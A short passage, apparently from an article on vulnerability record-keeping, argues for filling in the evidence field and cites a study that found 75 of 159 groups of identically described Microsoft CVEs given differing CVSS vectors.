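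The evidence field is the one a busy team will be most tempted to leave blank. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. In 75 of those groups, Microsoft had given the CVEs different CVSS vectors. It may have had good reasons, but a reader can't recover them from the descriptions.
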